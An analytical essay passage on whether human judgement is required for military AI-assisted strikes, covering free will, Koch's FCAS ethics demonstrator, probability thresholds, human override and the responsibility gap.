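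Omand describes the questions facing a person who approves a strike as trade-offs, "not mystical intuitions". Commanders could assign a weight to each consideration, and the software would log the weights and find the best option under them. Investigators could then read and challenge the weights, which they can hardly do with a decision someone made in three seconds under fire. Omand is writing about autonomous weapons, but a system that only recommends strikes could use the same method.

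In the lorry example, the log would record that somebody valued the death of a drilling crew at −30. An inquiry could ask why the figure was not −150, and the army could change it before the next strike. That would be an improvement, since few officers have to state such a trade-off.

An Aristotelian would reply that most of the judgement happens before the weighing, when somebody decides what goes on the list, because anything left off it, such as drilling firms, gets no weight. Omand accepts that the weights must be sensitive to context, but then something has to recognise which context this is, and Kant's regress starts again. McDowell's idea of silencing raises another difficulty. A wish to avenge dead comrades should get no weight at all, whereas danger to one's own troops should count heavily in some situations and perhaps not at all in others. A log of the commander's weights would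 also not explain how a neural network arrived at 92%.

Omand's best answer is that these objections compare the software with an ideal. McDowell describes a fully virtuous person, but armies have tired and frightened officers, and Aristotle noticed that pain can distort a person's view of what to do. If explicit weights led to fewer wrongful deaths than those officers' judgement, it would be strange to reject them because a wise person would do better still. Whether they would is an empirical question, and Omand predicts fewer errors without giving figures. The weights seem most useful as a record of policy that a commander can compare with the case at hand, though they don't show that anyone made the comparison.

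### Does the requirement need free will?

One reason to think that a commander can judge and software cannot is that the commander is free, while the software only does what its parts make it do. In *Who Decides What to Do?*, an article on military AI, Koch and Matter (2024) reserve responsibility for humans on the ground that humans have the capacity for freedom. If this freedom required choices that physical causes do not fix, the demand for human judgement would depend on a highly disputed philosophical claim.

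Masi discusses a common dilemma as the "standard argument against free will". If physical causes determine everything, including how atoms in the brain behave, free action seems impossible. If some brain events are random, as quantum physics permits, a choice that depends on them looks like luck.

In *A Theory of Physically Embodied and Causally Effective Agency* (2018), the systems engineer Kathryn Laskey builds on a proposal by the physicist Henry Stapp. Quantum theory, in John von Neumann's standard formulation, gives the probabilities of a measurement's possible outcomes but does not specify when the measurement takes place or what it measures. Stapp proposes that agents' choices determine both.

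Stapp uses the quantum Zeno effect to explain how such a choice could move an arm. Over a short interval, the chance that an undisturbed quantum system leaves its present state grows with the square of the time. If the system is measured ten times at even intervals, the chance that it leaves during each tenth of the interval is about a hundredth of what it would be over the whole interval without measurement, so the total chance falls to about a tenth. Rapid measurement can thus keep a system from changing much. According to Stapp, an agent could use this effect to influence large-scale brain activity.

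Laskey writes the theory as what she calls a causal Markov process. The probability of the next state, π(s | s′; a), depends on the present state s′ and the chosen action a. Physics determines π but not the choice of a. Engineers use much the same mathematics for robots, but a program selects the robot's action. Laskey concludes that if living agents choose in a way that programs do not, today's AI systems are "only simulations of intelligence".

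She argues that the theory is testable but grants that it may prove a dead end. A follow-up, *Agents with Free Will* (2022), offers a plan for evaluating it. The approach has other supporters. Kastner's *Agent Choice via Quantum Flux in Living Systems* (2026) presents a different model, in which many quantum states may correspond to one choice.

Adlam and colleagues raise a problem for quantum theories of agency in general. An agent has to copy information from its surroundings to build a model of them, and then copy the model to try out different actions, but no process can exactly copy an unknown quantum state. They also prove that even with unlimited perfect copies, a purely quantum system, in which no measurement-like collapse occurs, could not compare the simulated results and reliably carry out the best action. Stapp's theory has collapses, so the proof does not refute Laskey. But it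 gives her more reason to explain where ordinary, copyable information enters the brain's decisions, and why the quantum part is still needed after that.

A simpler worry is that even if physics leaves the choice open, we still need to explain why the commander held fire. If the commander's reasons explain it, those reasons seem to be what matters for freedom, with or without the quantum gap. If nothing explains it, the choice looks like luck again.

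Compatibilists, who hold that freedom is compatible with causation, start from a person's reasons for acting. Hume, a compatibilist, thought people are free when they act as they want to and nothing constrains them, even if their wants have causes. Aristotle had already treated an act as compelled when its source lies outside the person, who contributes nothing to it. More recent compatibilists ask whether someone can recognise reasons and respond to them. Aquinas is harder to classify. He thought that no particular good forces the will, because reason can always find something lacking in any such good. Jacob Andrews reads him as showing that a compatibilist need not be a determinist, since choice arises from an interplay of intellect and passion that leaves more than one outcome open.

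The compatibilist answer suits the requirement well. The careful commander would have refused if the second camera had shown a drilling rig. An army can test whether its officers respond to evidence in this way by varying the evidence in an exercise, without a physics experiment. A commander who would have approved whatever the picture showed has not judged the lorry, even if every neuron involved behaved unpredictably.

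Compatibilism makes it harder to draw a sharp line between people and machines, because software may also respond to changed evidence. Laskey's theory would provide such a line if it were true. But governments that disagree about metaphysics have to share this requirement, and they can if it assumes only what courts-martial already assume, that an officer can usually understand a reason and act on it.

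### Judging and answering for a judgement

If a future system could identify lorries, weigh harm and notice unusual facts as reliably as the best officers, even in situations nobody had foreseen, it would be hard to say that machines cannot judge, at least if performance can show judgement. But this would not show that the machine could answer for its judgement. When the families of the drilling firm's workers ask who killed their relatives and why, they are looking for somebody who can accept blame and owes them an explanation.

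The German philosopher Robert Spaemann gave a reason to think that no improvement in performance would change this. He argued in *Persons* (1996) that the difference between someone and something is a difference in kind. Features such as intelligence or self-awareness are not what make someone a person, so adding features to a thing will never turn it into someone. A sleeping man and a newborn child are persons although neither can reason at the moment. Persons also stand in a relation to their own nature. When they promise, for example, they commit themselves to acting in a certain way whatever they may feel like doing later. On this view, the software could carry out any step in the lorry case as a tool, but the act would always be some person's.

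Spaemann's argument does not rest on what machines can do, so evidence about their capabilities can neither refute nor support it. A critic will ask why an entity that reasoned, made commitments and kept them should count as a thing merely because of what it is made of. Spaemann was willing to recognise persons in other living species, so he isn't simply favouring humans, but he would have to explain why being alive matters so much.

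The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes nearly the opposite view. Military robots that have to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers should want them to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately. Such a robot might treat a reprimand as information and do better next time, which would make it valuably correctable. It would take a further argument to show that the robot deserved the reprimand, or that punishing it would give the victims' families any justice. A compatibilist may find such an argument harder to rule out than Spaemann did, because a machine that understood blame and changed its conduct for the right reasons would have much of what compatibilists look for in people.

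Current proposals do not go that far. Omand thinks training can make an AI act ethically, but denies that machines are moral agents in any philosophically robust sense and holds the commander who set the weights accountable. The Delphi critics likewise argue that a model without agency cannot be accountable for its decisions.

If people must decide because machines judge badly, the case for human judgement weakens as the software improves, and it may already have failed for some tasks, such as matching the outline of a vehicle. Better software does not weaken the case if the reason is that only people can answer for killing. But that reason alone requires only that someone be answerable, and that person might be the general who approved the system a year earlier. Requiring the commander to examine the target as well depends on the further premise that answering for a particular death involves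 having had one's own reasons for causing it.

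## How did a theory of mind and will become engineering requirements?

Wolfgang Koch believes that only people can be responsible for killing, and he has tried to work out what the engineers who build the machines must therefore do. He is a physicist who specialises in combining sensor data, and the chief scientist of Fraunhofer FKIE, a German defence research institute. His main example is the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which France and Germany launched in 2017 and Spain joined later. The three countries wanted a new fighter that would fly with a group of drones from about 2040. A "combat cloud", a network for sharing and analysing data, would connect them to other aircraft, sensors and weapons.

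In 2019 FKIE and Airbus, the main German contractor, set up a working group on responsible technology for FCAS. Fraunhofer FKIE describes it as an independent panel that would propose ethical and legal "guard rails", with members from the defence and foreign ministries, foundations, universities and think tanks. Its independence was limited, however, because Airbus contracted FKIE and a Munich company to build the group's demonstrator, partly to prepare for the "ethical approval" of FCAS, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*. A panel co-founded by the manufacturer is well placed to learn what engineers can build, but less likely to conclude that they shouldn't build it.

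### Soldiers who know what they are doing

*Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) starts from the ideas of Wolf von Baudissin (1907–1993), the general who did most to shape the thinking behind the Bundeswehr, West Germany's post-war armed forces. Baudissin thought that the more lethal and far-reaching weapons became, the more the people behind them had to know what they were doing. A soldier without moral commitment risked becoming a "mere functionary of violence". But in 1957 he welcomed automation because it would free people for work that suits human beings.

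The Bundeswehr's leadership doctrine, *Innere Führung*, treats soldiers as citizens in uniform who keep their own conscience. Its 2018 concept paper, which Koch quotes, characterizes military leadership by the personal responsibility of decision-makers and the implementation of their will in every situation. Koch turns this description of officers into a requirement for their equipment. In his view, a targeting system would be defective if it left nobody sure who had decided or did something nobody wanted, even if it hit a real launcher.

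Koch also draws on three philosophical sources. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, wrote that a soldier needs "courage of responsibility" before an outside judge or before conscience. Josef Pieper, a twentieth-century German philosopher of the virtues, held that only the prudent can be brave, where prudence means seeing reality as it is. On this view, an air commander needs an accurate picture of the situation before boldness. Koch also takes up Kant's call to have the courage to use one's own understanding. Kant exempted soldiers on duty from that demand, but Koch applies it to them.

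### Four kinds of assistance

Koch starts from the claim that only persons perceive intelligently and act autonomously. He writes that a person is "somebody" and not "something", a distinction Spaemann also makes, and suggests that "artificial instinct" might be a better reading of "AI". If he is right, a machine can assist a commander's perceiving and willing but cannot take them over. Koch therefore describes two kinds of machine, one to assist each capacity.

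Cognitive assistance combines sensor data, observers' reports and background knowledge into a picture of the situation. Volitive assistance turns a person's decision into a long chain of automatic commands. In the lorry case, cognitive assistance would match the camera image with radio signals and put a symbol on the map. If the commander then decided to strike, volitive assistance would choose a drone, plan its route, keep a camera on the lorry and time the attack.

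Sensors and algorithms can fail without the user noticing. A sensor may malfunction, or an enemy may take it over and feed it false data. An algorithm may detect objects that aren't there or miss ones that are. Koch also lists "data incest", in which the same information returns by another route and looks like new evidence. If two drones relay a single sighting of the lorry, the commander may mistake it for two independent sightings. Users also make errors when they trust a system blindly or refuse to use it.

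Koch therefore asks what it would mean to use such machines rightly. Like Aquinas, he holds that the mind aims at the true and the will at the good. He defines truth as "equivalence between awareness and the actual situation", and goodness as "equivalence between the choices made and norms". The first definition leads to reflective assistance, which prompts the user to question the picture of the situation, and the second to normative assistance, which checks the options against rules. In the slide presentation *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (Koch and Grohs, 2023), the questions for reflective assistance are whether the picture is reliable, plausible and intact, and those for normative assistance are whether the means are adequate and whether there are enough data.

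No software can apply the definition of truth directly, because a program can compare its picture of a situation only with other pictures, never with the situation itself. Reflective assistance can still look for warning signs, such as two sensors that disagree or a lorry unlike anything in the training data, but it will find none if every sensor is wrong in the same way.

The definition of goodness causes more trouble because Koch, for simplicity, limits the norms to the rules of engagement. Yet he also says that responsibility includes the willingness to act well when rules are missing or contradict each other, and he doubts that anyone could reduce human conduct to well-defined rules. Suppose the rules allow a strike on the lorry, but the commander sees children climbing onto it, which nobody who wrote the rules foresaw. Firing would count as good by the definition, although by Koch's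 own account of responsibility the commander should at least stop and think. He could avoid the conflict by including conscience and the whole of the law among the norms, but then the software would be checking only some of them. A green tick from the normative function would mean only that no programmed rule forbids the strike, and the display should state this.

### Who answers, for whom and to whom

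Koch traces the word "responsibility" to the courtroom, where a judge calls on people to respond to questions about what they did. He divides the idea into three questions.

For Koch, those who bear responsibility include researchers, developers, the officials who certify equipment and the people who prepare and carry out operations, so the commander who approves the strike on the lorry is only one of many. Koch thinks that, strictly speaking, persons can be responsible only for other persons, in a relationship of care and trust that looks to the future. In the lorry case, these would include the commander's own troops, the neighbours and whoever is in the cab. Responsibility extends to animals, cultural heritage and the environment only through their connection with people. In his account, those responsible must justify themselves to a personal authority who judges them afterwards.

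Koch concludes that no machine can act responsibly or irresponsibly. A "good" system encourages morally acceptable and effective use, while an "evil" one makes irresponsible use easy. This distinction is helpful for judging interfaces. A screen that shows "92%" and a large green button, with the evidence three menus away, makes it easy to decide as the second commander did, having seen only the score.

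At the end of the derivation are four requirements for the engineers:

- The system must give users enough awareness of the situation to act responsibly.
- It must identify responsible options for action.
- Its proposals must be plausible to the user throughout.
- It must withstand failures and hostile interference.

The first requirement would let the commander with four minutes know how old the image is and who lives nearby. The second would show options such as waiting or using a smaller weapon, as well as "approve" and "reject". The third would let the commander find out why the software classifies the lorry as a launcher, and the fourth would prevent a jammed or hijacked sensor from distorting the commander's information unnoticed.

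None of the four includes a quantity, so an engineer cannot tell from them whether one camera angle is enough or how many false flags an hour are tolerable. Koch responded by building something officers could try out.

### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

In April 2021, the working group decided to build the demonstrator. It discussed a first version in October 2022 and a second in March 2023, according to the timeline in Koch and Grohs's slides. The German air force helped choose the mission, an attack on enemy air defences. In the version on the slides, the aim is to destroy a hostile power relay station near the town of Affoltern. The enemy has concentrated SA-22 batteries around the town. The SA-22, or Pantsir, is a Russian air-defence system with missiles and guns mounted on a lorry. A drone flies ahead to find the batteries.

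This is nearly the lorry problem. The slides warn that a tarpaulin may cover the weapons, that camouflage varies, and that many civilian lorries look similar. Many of the attacker's own lorries also look similar, and some SA-22s are mounted on military lorries of German origin. A battery that has just stopped needs about five minutes before it can fire. Once ready, it can launch four to six seconds after picking up a target. An operator may therefore have minutes to study a lorry that has just stopped, but almost no time if the battery is ready to fire.

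The user plays the drone's sensor operator. In Koch's design, the user searches for vehicles both with and without AI support, to compare the two. The software highlights objects and labels each with a type and a confidence level. The user can open a confirmation dialogue for each object, which enlarges the image and marks the features the software has recognised. It brings in other data sources and shows which kind of sensor "tipped the scales" towards classifying the object as hostile, with a confidence level for each kind. The dialogue also checks the rules of engagement, as far as fixed algorithms can, and asks the user to confirm the result.

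Koch wants this to produce "meaningful authorization", in which soldiers weigh a recommendation themselves rather than confirm it out of trust in the system. The dialogue fits that aim well because it prompts for reasons about this particular lorry. But Koch calls it optional, so the careful commander would open it and the other could carry on without it. Designers could make judgement more likely by requiring the dialogue whenever time allows, though users could still click through it.

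*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that FKIE, Airbus and the Munich company built. It runs in a web browser and shows an artificial video from an Airbus pilot-training simulator, with military vehicles among civilian buildings. An Airbus recognition program marks suspected air-defence systems, and the user confirms each one, rejects it or flags it for further investigation.

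The recognition program was a black box even to the people who built the demonstrator. To explain its output, they used LIME, a method that works with any image classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of an image, measures how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model that imitates the classifier for that one image. It then colours the parts of the image that most affected the output. If the colours fall on mud around the wheels, the user has a good reason to reject the "launcher" flag. If they fall on a long shape under a tarpaulin, the user learns that the shape drove the classification, but still doesn't know whether it is a launch tube or a drill.

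The paper by Osswald and colleagues describes the image explanation but omits the comparison between sensors and the check of the rules of engagement, the parts of Koch's design that could bring in evidence from outside the image. The program records how users react, but the paper reports no results from those records. It shows that engineers could build such an interface but gives no evidence that officers judge better with it. A useful test would plant false flags in the video and measure, with and without the heatmap, how often users reject them and how many real launchers they reject by mistake.

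In the 2024 interview *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, published in Ethics and Armed Forces, Koch says the demonstrator shows soldiers what AI can do, can barely do and can't do, and that an enemy can disrupt AI. He also calls the demonstrator a "Requirement Definator", a tool the air force, researchers and industry use to find out what to demand of the real system, so testing was perhaps never its main purpose.

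### How sure is sure enough?

Normative assistance needs rules that a computer can apply. Drawing on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer, Koch separates legal principles that engineers can translate into algorithms from those they can't. He says they can't translate proportionality because it requires people to weigh values. He thinks they might be able to translate the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants if someone sets a probability threshold. The system could treat a person as a combatant only above that threshold and could not attack automatically below it.

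Koch points out that military reports already tie words to numbers. In his list, "possibly" means below 30%, "likely" means 30 to 90% and "probable" means above 90%. These categories are so rough that an officer who hears only "likely" cannot distinguish a lorry with an 89% chance of being a launcher from one with a 35% chance, which probably isn't a launcher.

A flag is also easy to put in the wrong category, because flags are less reliable where launchers are rare. In an invented district with 1,000 lorries, of which 20 are launchers, software that finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other lorries would produce 19 true flags and about 20 false ones. Only about half the flags are right, so a flag alone makes a lorry "likely" to be a launcher, which is far below "probable".

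If the enemy moves in more batteries and 200 of the 1,000 lorries are now launchers, the same software flags 190 launchers and 16 ordinary lorries. About 92% of its flags are now right, which is enough for "probable", even though each lorry looks the same as before. A threshold on the classifier's score is therefore safe only if somebody keeps estimating how common launchers are in the area, and an enemy will try to make that hard.

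A second source of evidence can help a great deal. In the earlier example of a district with 20 launchers, a radio sensor might detect signals from 90% of the launchers and wrongly report them from 5% of ordinary lorries. If the operator accepts only flags that this sensor supports, about 17 launchers and one ordinary lorry remain. About 95% of the accepted flags are now right, but the operator misses two more launchers. This works only if the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. If the "second source" is really the first camera's report arriving by another route, all 20 false flags remain. So the comparison of sensors in Koch's dialogue could help much more than a sharper picture or a heatmap, both of which rely on the same image.

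Koch worries that using a threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. If the scores are accurate and every target scores exactly 98%, two attacks in 100 will hit the wrong thing. At 90%, ten will. Most targets would probably score above the minimum, so the real error rate would be lower, but whoever set the minimum would have accepted those odds for targets that only just meet it.

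Commanders also make mistakes without thresholds, and leaving the number unwritten saves nobody. If officers working without the software hit civilians five times in 100, the change would save lives. But a predicted error rate doesn't entitle a commander to stop checking the target. If another minute of video could settle whether the lorry rated at 98% is a launcher, and waiting endangers nobody, the commander's legal duty to verify requires waiting. A threshold can serve as a minimum for an attack, as long as nobody treats passing it as sufficient. Koch's wording, in which the system cannot attack below the threshold, is compatible with that.

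### Can people stay superior to an automatic system?

The 2022 paper gives engineers the task of guaranteeing that human decision-makers "always have full superiority of information, decision-making, and options of action". Koch (2024), which he calls a somewhat provocative opinion essay, accepts that combat decisions must sometimes be automatic. In those cases, people make the ethical choices beforehand by setting the system's parameters. The operator becomes the human in the loop by overruling the system when the situation calls for it, and this "nevertheless" must always remain possible.

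Both positions appear in both texts, so they don't show a change of mind. The 2022 paper already allows fully automated weapons on drones, and even calls them necessary in some situations, provided that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible. The 2024 essay repeats the demand for full human superiority.

The two positions conflict if superiority means that a person judges every attack, because nobody judges an automatic one. They are consistent if it means authority over the system, so that people decide whether to use it, set its limits and can stop it. Koch seems to mean the second. His example in the Ethics and Armed Forces interview is a frigate's automatic defences against missiles that skim the waves. The commander switches the defences on deliberately, and wouldn't during Kiel Week, a sailing festival in northern Germany. Other people chose the settings earlier. Responsibility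 lies with those who use, build and design the system.

The frigate is a good example because its commander can foresee nearly everything that matters. At sea in wartime, an object approaching very low and very fast is almost certainly a missile. The roads around Affoltern are more like Kiel Week. Military and civilian lorries share them and are hard to tell apart under tarpaulins, and whoever sets the parameters the day before can't know that a drilling firm will start work there in the morning. So the argument for defending a ship automatically doesn't justify automatic attacks in the demonstrator's own scenario.

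According to FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), participants in the working group drew a similar comparison with the Patriot air-defence system, which had used highly automated functions for 30 years "without raising any significant questions". That is too generous, because Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in the Iraq war in 2003, killing three airmen. The minutes do add that people perform Patriot's legally and ethically critical functions.

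Much therefore depends on the "nevertheless", which works only if the operator has time to intervene and some reason to think that the system is wrong. Koch (2024) casts doubt on the second condition by calling full explainability a promise that seems "unfulfillable". He hopes to turn black boxes into grey ones, which show the user some of what drives the output. That is enough for an operator who notices a drilling rig in the picture, but it does not help one who has only the system's own picture. In that case, the demand for full superiority of information looks impossible to meet.

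Koch offers the hunter and his dog as a model of trust without full explanation. The hunter doesn't know what goes on inside the dog but has worked with it long enough to know how to use it. People rely on many instruments this way, and the comparison supports Koch's emphasis on training. But the hunter's experience remains useful because the dog changes little from one season to the next, whereas a software update can change a classifier overnight, and the enemy is trying to make it misclassify.

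Ansgar Rieks, a retired general and former deputy chief of the German air force who took part in the same interview, also insists that the person in the cockpit must be able to override the machine. He cites the 2009 landing of an airliner on the Hudson River, which he thinks the software would almost certainly have rejected. But he also cites the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, which the aircraft's warning systems would have prevented if a controller under great pressure had not intervened. An override helps only when the person's judgement is better than the machine's, and engineers cannot guarantee that through design.

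Operators also have reasons not to press it. Rieks says that if they follow bad advice, people will ask why they trusted the system, and if they reject good advice, people will ask why they ignored such a good system. He reports a trial of an AI for operational planning in which the air force's operators said they would always have made the same choice as the software. This made him think, because software that only repeats what people already believe is of little use. Their agreement could mean either that the software had learned their judgement or that they found its proposals easy to accept once they had seen them.

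Koch expects the machine's role to grow. In the 2022 paper, the first software assistants handle the simple rules of engagement and leave the complex ones to people, but the system might take over more as operators come to trust it. In the interview, he argues that strict rules can prevent a victory, as they would have for the program that beat a Go champion with an unexpected move, and that with drone swarms "you have to let the AI off the leash". Rieks replies that aviation regulators have never certified such unpredictable systems, and that the only solution is to set limits for the AI and stop it when it exceeds them.

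The two demands are compatible, but only in a weaker form than "always" and "full" suggest. In an automatic attack, the system replaces the operator's judgement about the particular target. People have decided beforehand what kinds of target to attack and how sure the system must be, and the operator can still decide whether to interrupt. That may be the right arrangement for a ship under missile attack, but calling it full superiority in decision-making understates how much judgement the operator has given up.

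### Do the requirements need the theory?

A materialist who thinks minds are computations could accept all four requirements. Any air force wants an accurate picture, lawful options, believable proposals and equipment that keeps working under jamming. The ICRC derived similar conditions from the law.

FCAS itself provides a second route to engineering requirements. FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021) presents an Airbus white paper in which engineers assessed eight uses of AI with a checklist for trustworthy AI that an expert group had written for the European Union. The checklist covers human oversight, robustness, transparency and accountability, among other things, but not whether persons are a special kind of being. The working group also considered IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for identifying the values a system affects and turning them into requirements, although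 the FCAS Forum minutes record doubts that it would fully apply to FCAS.

So the theory is not necessary for the list, and it isn't sufficient either, because the details came from elsewhere. Air force officers supplied scenarios, a lawyer commented on what algorithms can do with the law, and the 30% and 90% marks came from military reporting practice.

The theory would matter if it ruled out something that other views allow. It says that a machine can never be the responsible party, however well it performs, but courts and armies already assume this, so today the claim changes little. Koch also permits automatic killing when a person is responsible for the system, although the idea that only a person can will a death might seem to forbid it. His limit on value judgements is partly technical. He writes that engineers cannot overcome it "from today's point of view", because no technological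 solution is in sight, which leaves open what should happen if one appears.

At the 2023 meeting, participants asked whether an AI has to understand a rule or only comply with it. Koch holds that a machine cannot understand anything in the full sense, so engineers can require only compliance from it, and a person has to understand the rule. Someone who thinks that machines might understand would say that the answer depends on the machine. For the systems of 2023, both would have told engineers to test compliance and keep a person who understands the rule. They would disagree if a later system passed every test of understanding, because only someone who thinks machines might understand could then accept removing the person.

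The theory seems to influence Koch's proposals for people most. He wants officers to acquire virtues through practice, and suggests using the demonstrator as a simulator for this. He also wants military education to include digital ethics, and asks whether the Bundeswehr should rethink its oath in the spirit of the Hippocratic one. An engineer could satisfy the four requirements without any of this, but the requirements cannot give officers the habit or conviction that leads them to open the confirmation dialogue when nobody is checking.

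Koch worries about where that conviction will come from. In the Ethics and Armed Forces interview, he says that the founders of *Innere Führung* drew it from Christianity, while perhaps half of today's soldiers belong to no church. Fortunately, the requirements have other supports. Soldiers and engineers who reject Koch's view of the person can still agree that nobody should approve a strike without looking at the lorry.

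### After the joint fighter

The programme for which Koch designed all this dropped its planned fighter jet in June 2026, after Airbus and the French company Dassault had quarrelled for years over control and specifications. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reported on 8 June that Chancellor Merz and President Macron had given up on the fighter, which was at the centre of the €100 billion project. AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* quotes a German official saying that the "actual core of FCAS" would continue as a European system, a "nervous system" linking aircraft, drones and other equipment. Two days later, according to *From Fighter to Cloud* (Tran, 2026), Merz presented the combat cloud as a central Franco-German project and said the defence ministers would work out the details before a meeting in July.

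Political support does not guarantee that the work will continue. A policy brief from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) notes that the dispute over the fighter had also stalled the programme's other parts, and that existing contracts for the cloud, engines and sensors had expired or would expire. In October, CSDS's *After FCAS* (2026) still said that a shared digital backbone "could be" Europe's biggest strategic opportunity.

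Koch's requirements could survive the loss of the joint fighter because he placed the assistance functions in the combat cloud. A cloud that serves several kinds of aircraft could still carry them if the governments that pay for it want them. The human override is more at risk. Rieks argued that a pilot must fly with the drones because an enemy may jam the data link, leaving nobody further away able to intervene. Merz has openly questioned whether a new manned fighter makes sense for Germany. Linnemann (2026) reported in *Schweden oder Briten* that the government had not chosen a successor project by 23 October, although defence officials were said to prefer building a jet with Sweden and Spain to joining Britain, Italy and Japan. If Germany ended up with drones and a cloud but no crewed aircraft near them, an operator's overriding "nevertheless" would have to be sent over a data link that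 an enemy may jam.

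## Who is responsible for a decision a machine helped to make?

Suppose the commander fires, and the lorry turns out to belong to the drilling firm. The explosion kills two of the firm's workers and a woman in the house next door. An inquiry could interview everyone on Koch's list of responsible people, from the researchers to the officer who gave the order, and still not establish whom the families may fairly blame, because people can help to cause a death without being at fault. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van is one example.

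### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known, or been able to find out, what they were doing. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) defines responsible people as those who know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle doesn't meet the knowledge condition. But ignorance excuses people only if they aren't at fault for it. A commander who had a second camera and never looked at its picture can't use "I didn't see the drill" as an excuse.

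Control is harder to define. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains and extends an influential compatibilist account that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On that account, a person controls an action only if the process that led to it is reasons-responsive, meaning that, given a strong reason to act differently, the process would lead the person to recognise that reason and act differently in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. The account excuses a person with agoraphobia who sees an injured stranger in the street and knows that helping would be right, but cannot leave the house.

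The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. People make a process their own by believing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't use the toss as an excuse, because they knowingly chose a process that doesn't respond to reasons.

The coin example shows what is wrong with the commander who looked only at "92%". Approving whatever scores above 90% is a process that responds to the score but not to a drilling rig in plain view. Such unresponsiveness excuses someone with a phobia, but this commander could have used a better process and is to blame for choosing not to.

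### The responsibility gap

According to Matthias, responsibility for what an ordinary machine does depends on its instruction manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who starts the machine accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is at fault. Matthias thinks machines that keep learning in use disrupt this arrangement. He imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command this, and the programmer can point out that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned after landing.

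Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar thought to weapons. His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could foresee what it would do.
2. Some machines will behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators could foresee or control.
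3. When such behaviour causes harm, it is therefore unfair to hold the makers or operators responsible.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that machines cause.
6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. So it is wrong to fight with such machines.

Matthias only describes the responsibility gap and asks society to deal with it, since he thinks people won't give up the machines. Sparrow makes the moral argument that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided on the death and why.

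Whether a person is responsible for a machine's error depends largely on what they must have been able to foresee. Matthias argues that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because such statistics are no guarantee against errors. But we often blame people for risks that they understood only in general. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. A ministry that fields a classifier knowing that 8% of its flags are wrong can foresee that some strikes will kill the wrong people, although it can't say which strikes. Few deaths fall into the responsibility gap if foreseeing that kind of harm is enough, but many do if the person must have been able to foresee the particular error.

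### When somebody approves the strike

Sparrow thought that requiring a human operator to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the "short-to-medium term", until the pace of battle made the operator a hindrance. On the face of it he was right, because the missile hits the lorry only if the commander approves, and so the commander controls whether those people die.

But the commander may control the button and know very little about the lorry, so the argument now depends on what the commander could have known. The argument is that software sometimes has so much more information than the person approving its output, or works so much faster, that no amount of care would have revealed the mistake. If the developers couldn't have foreseen it either, then again nobody is to blame, even though somebody approved the output.

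One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He calls it a "trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program exists for places that have no such expert. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* gives a military example, in which a ship's defences must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds and fire only while an operator holds down a button. The operator authorises every shot but can't judge any of them. Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to create such a post in order to have someone to blame.

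The revised argument has a weakness that the original lacks, because armed forces can do much to reduce an approver's ignorance, whereas nobody can make a learning machine's every future move predictable. They can add a camera, show the evidence behind the score, or forbid the software's use where there is no time to check. The commander of the ship has few such options, while the officer watching a parked lorry usually has several. If a force could have provided these options and didn't, somebody is responsible for that failure.

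### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners were the first to use the phrase "meaningful human control", and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complain that engineers could not tell what it required. They apply Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions, which were meant for one person's mind, to a whole system of people, machines and procedures.

Their "tracking" condition is that the arrangement must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons concern. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if their belief would have changed had the facts been different. In their example, an image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them fails this test because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. In the lorry case, the software and the people checking it meet the condition only if they would have dropped the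 flag had there been a drill under the tarpaulin, including on other roads and in other weather. How reliably they must do this depends on the purpose.

The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

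The requirement that one person have both kinds of understanding matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders agree, but they have had too little training and think the weapon is better than it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap, because no one satisfies the condition even though nobody has bad intentions. Decision-support software seems especially prone to this, because programmers can always tell themselves that a person will check. Machine advice may also weaken the user's feeling of responsibility, an effect researchers have tried to measure.

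The gap in responsibility may not be complete in this example. If the programmers knew that the commanders overrated the weapon but didn't tell them, the families can blame the programmers for their silence. Several people would then deserve some blame for smaller failures that led to the deaths, though nobody would deserve the whole blame.

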